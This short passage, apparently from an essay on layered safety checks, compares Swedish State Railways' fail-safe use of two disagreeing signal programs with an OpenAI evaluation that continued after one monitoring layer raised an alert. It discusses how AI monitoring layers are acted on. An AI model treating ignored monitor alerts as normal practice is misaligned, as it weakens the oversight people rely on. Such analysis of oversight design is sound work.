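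The benefit of an extra layer also depends on what the company does when the layers disagree. Knight and Leveson mention that Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and switched the lights to red if the programs gave different results. The railway could stop the trains without knowing which program was right. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff had an alert from one layer but let the evaluation continue.
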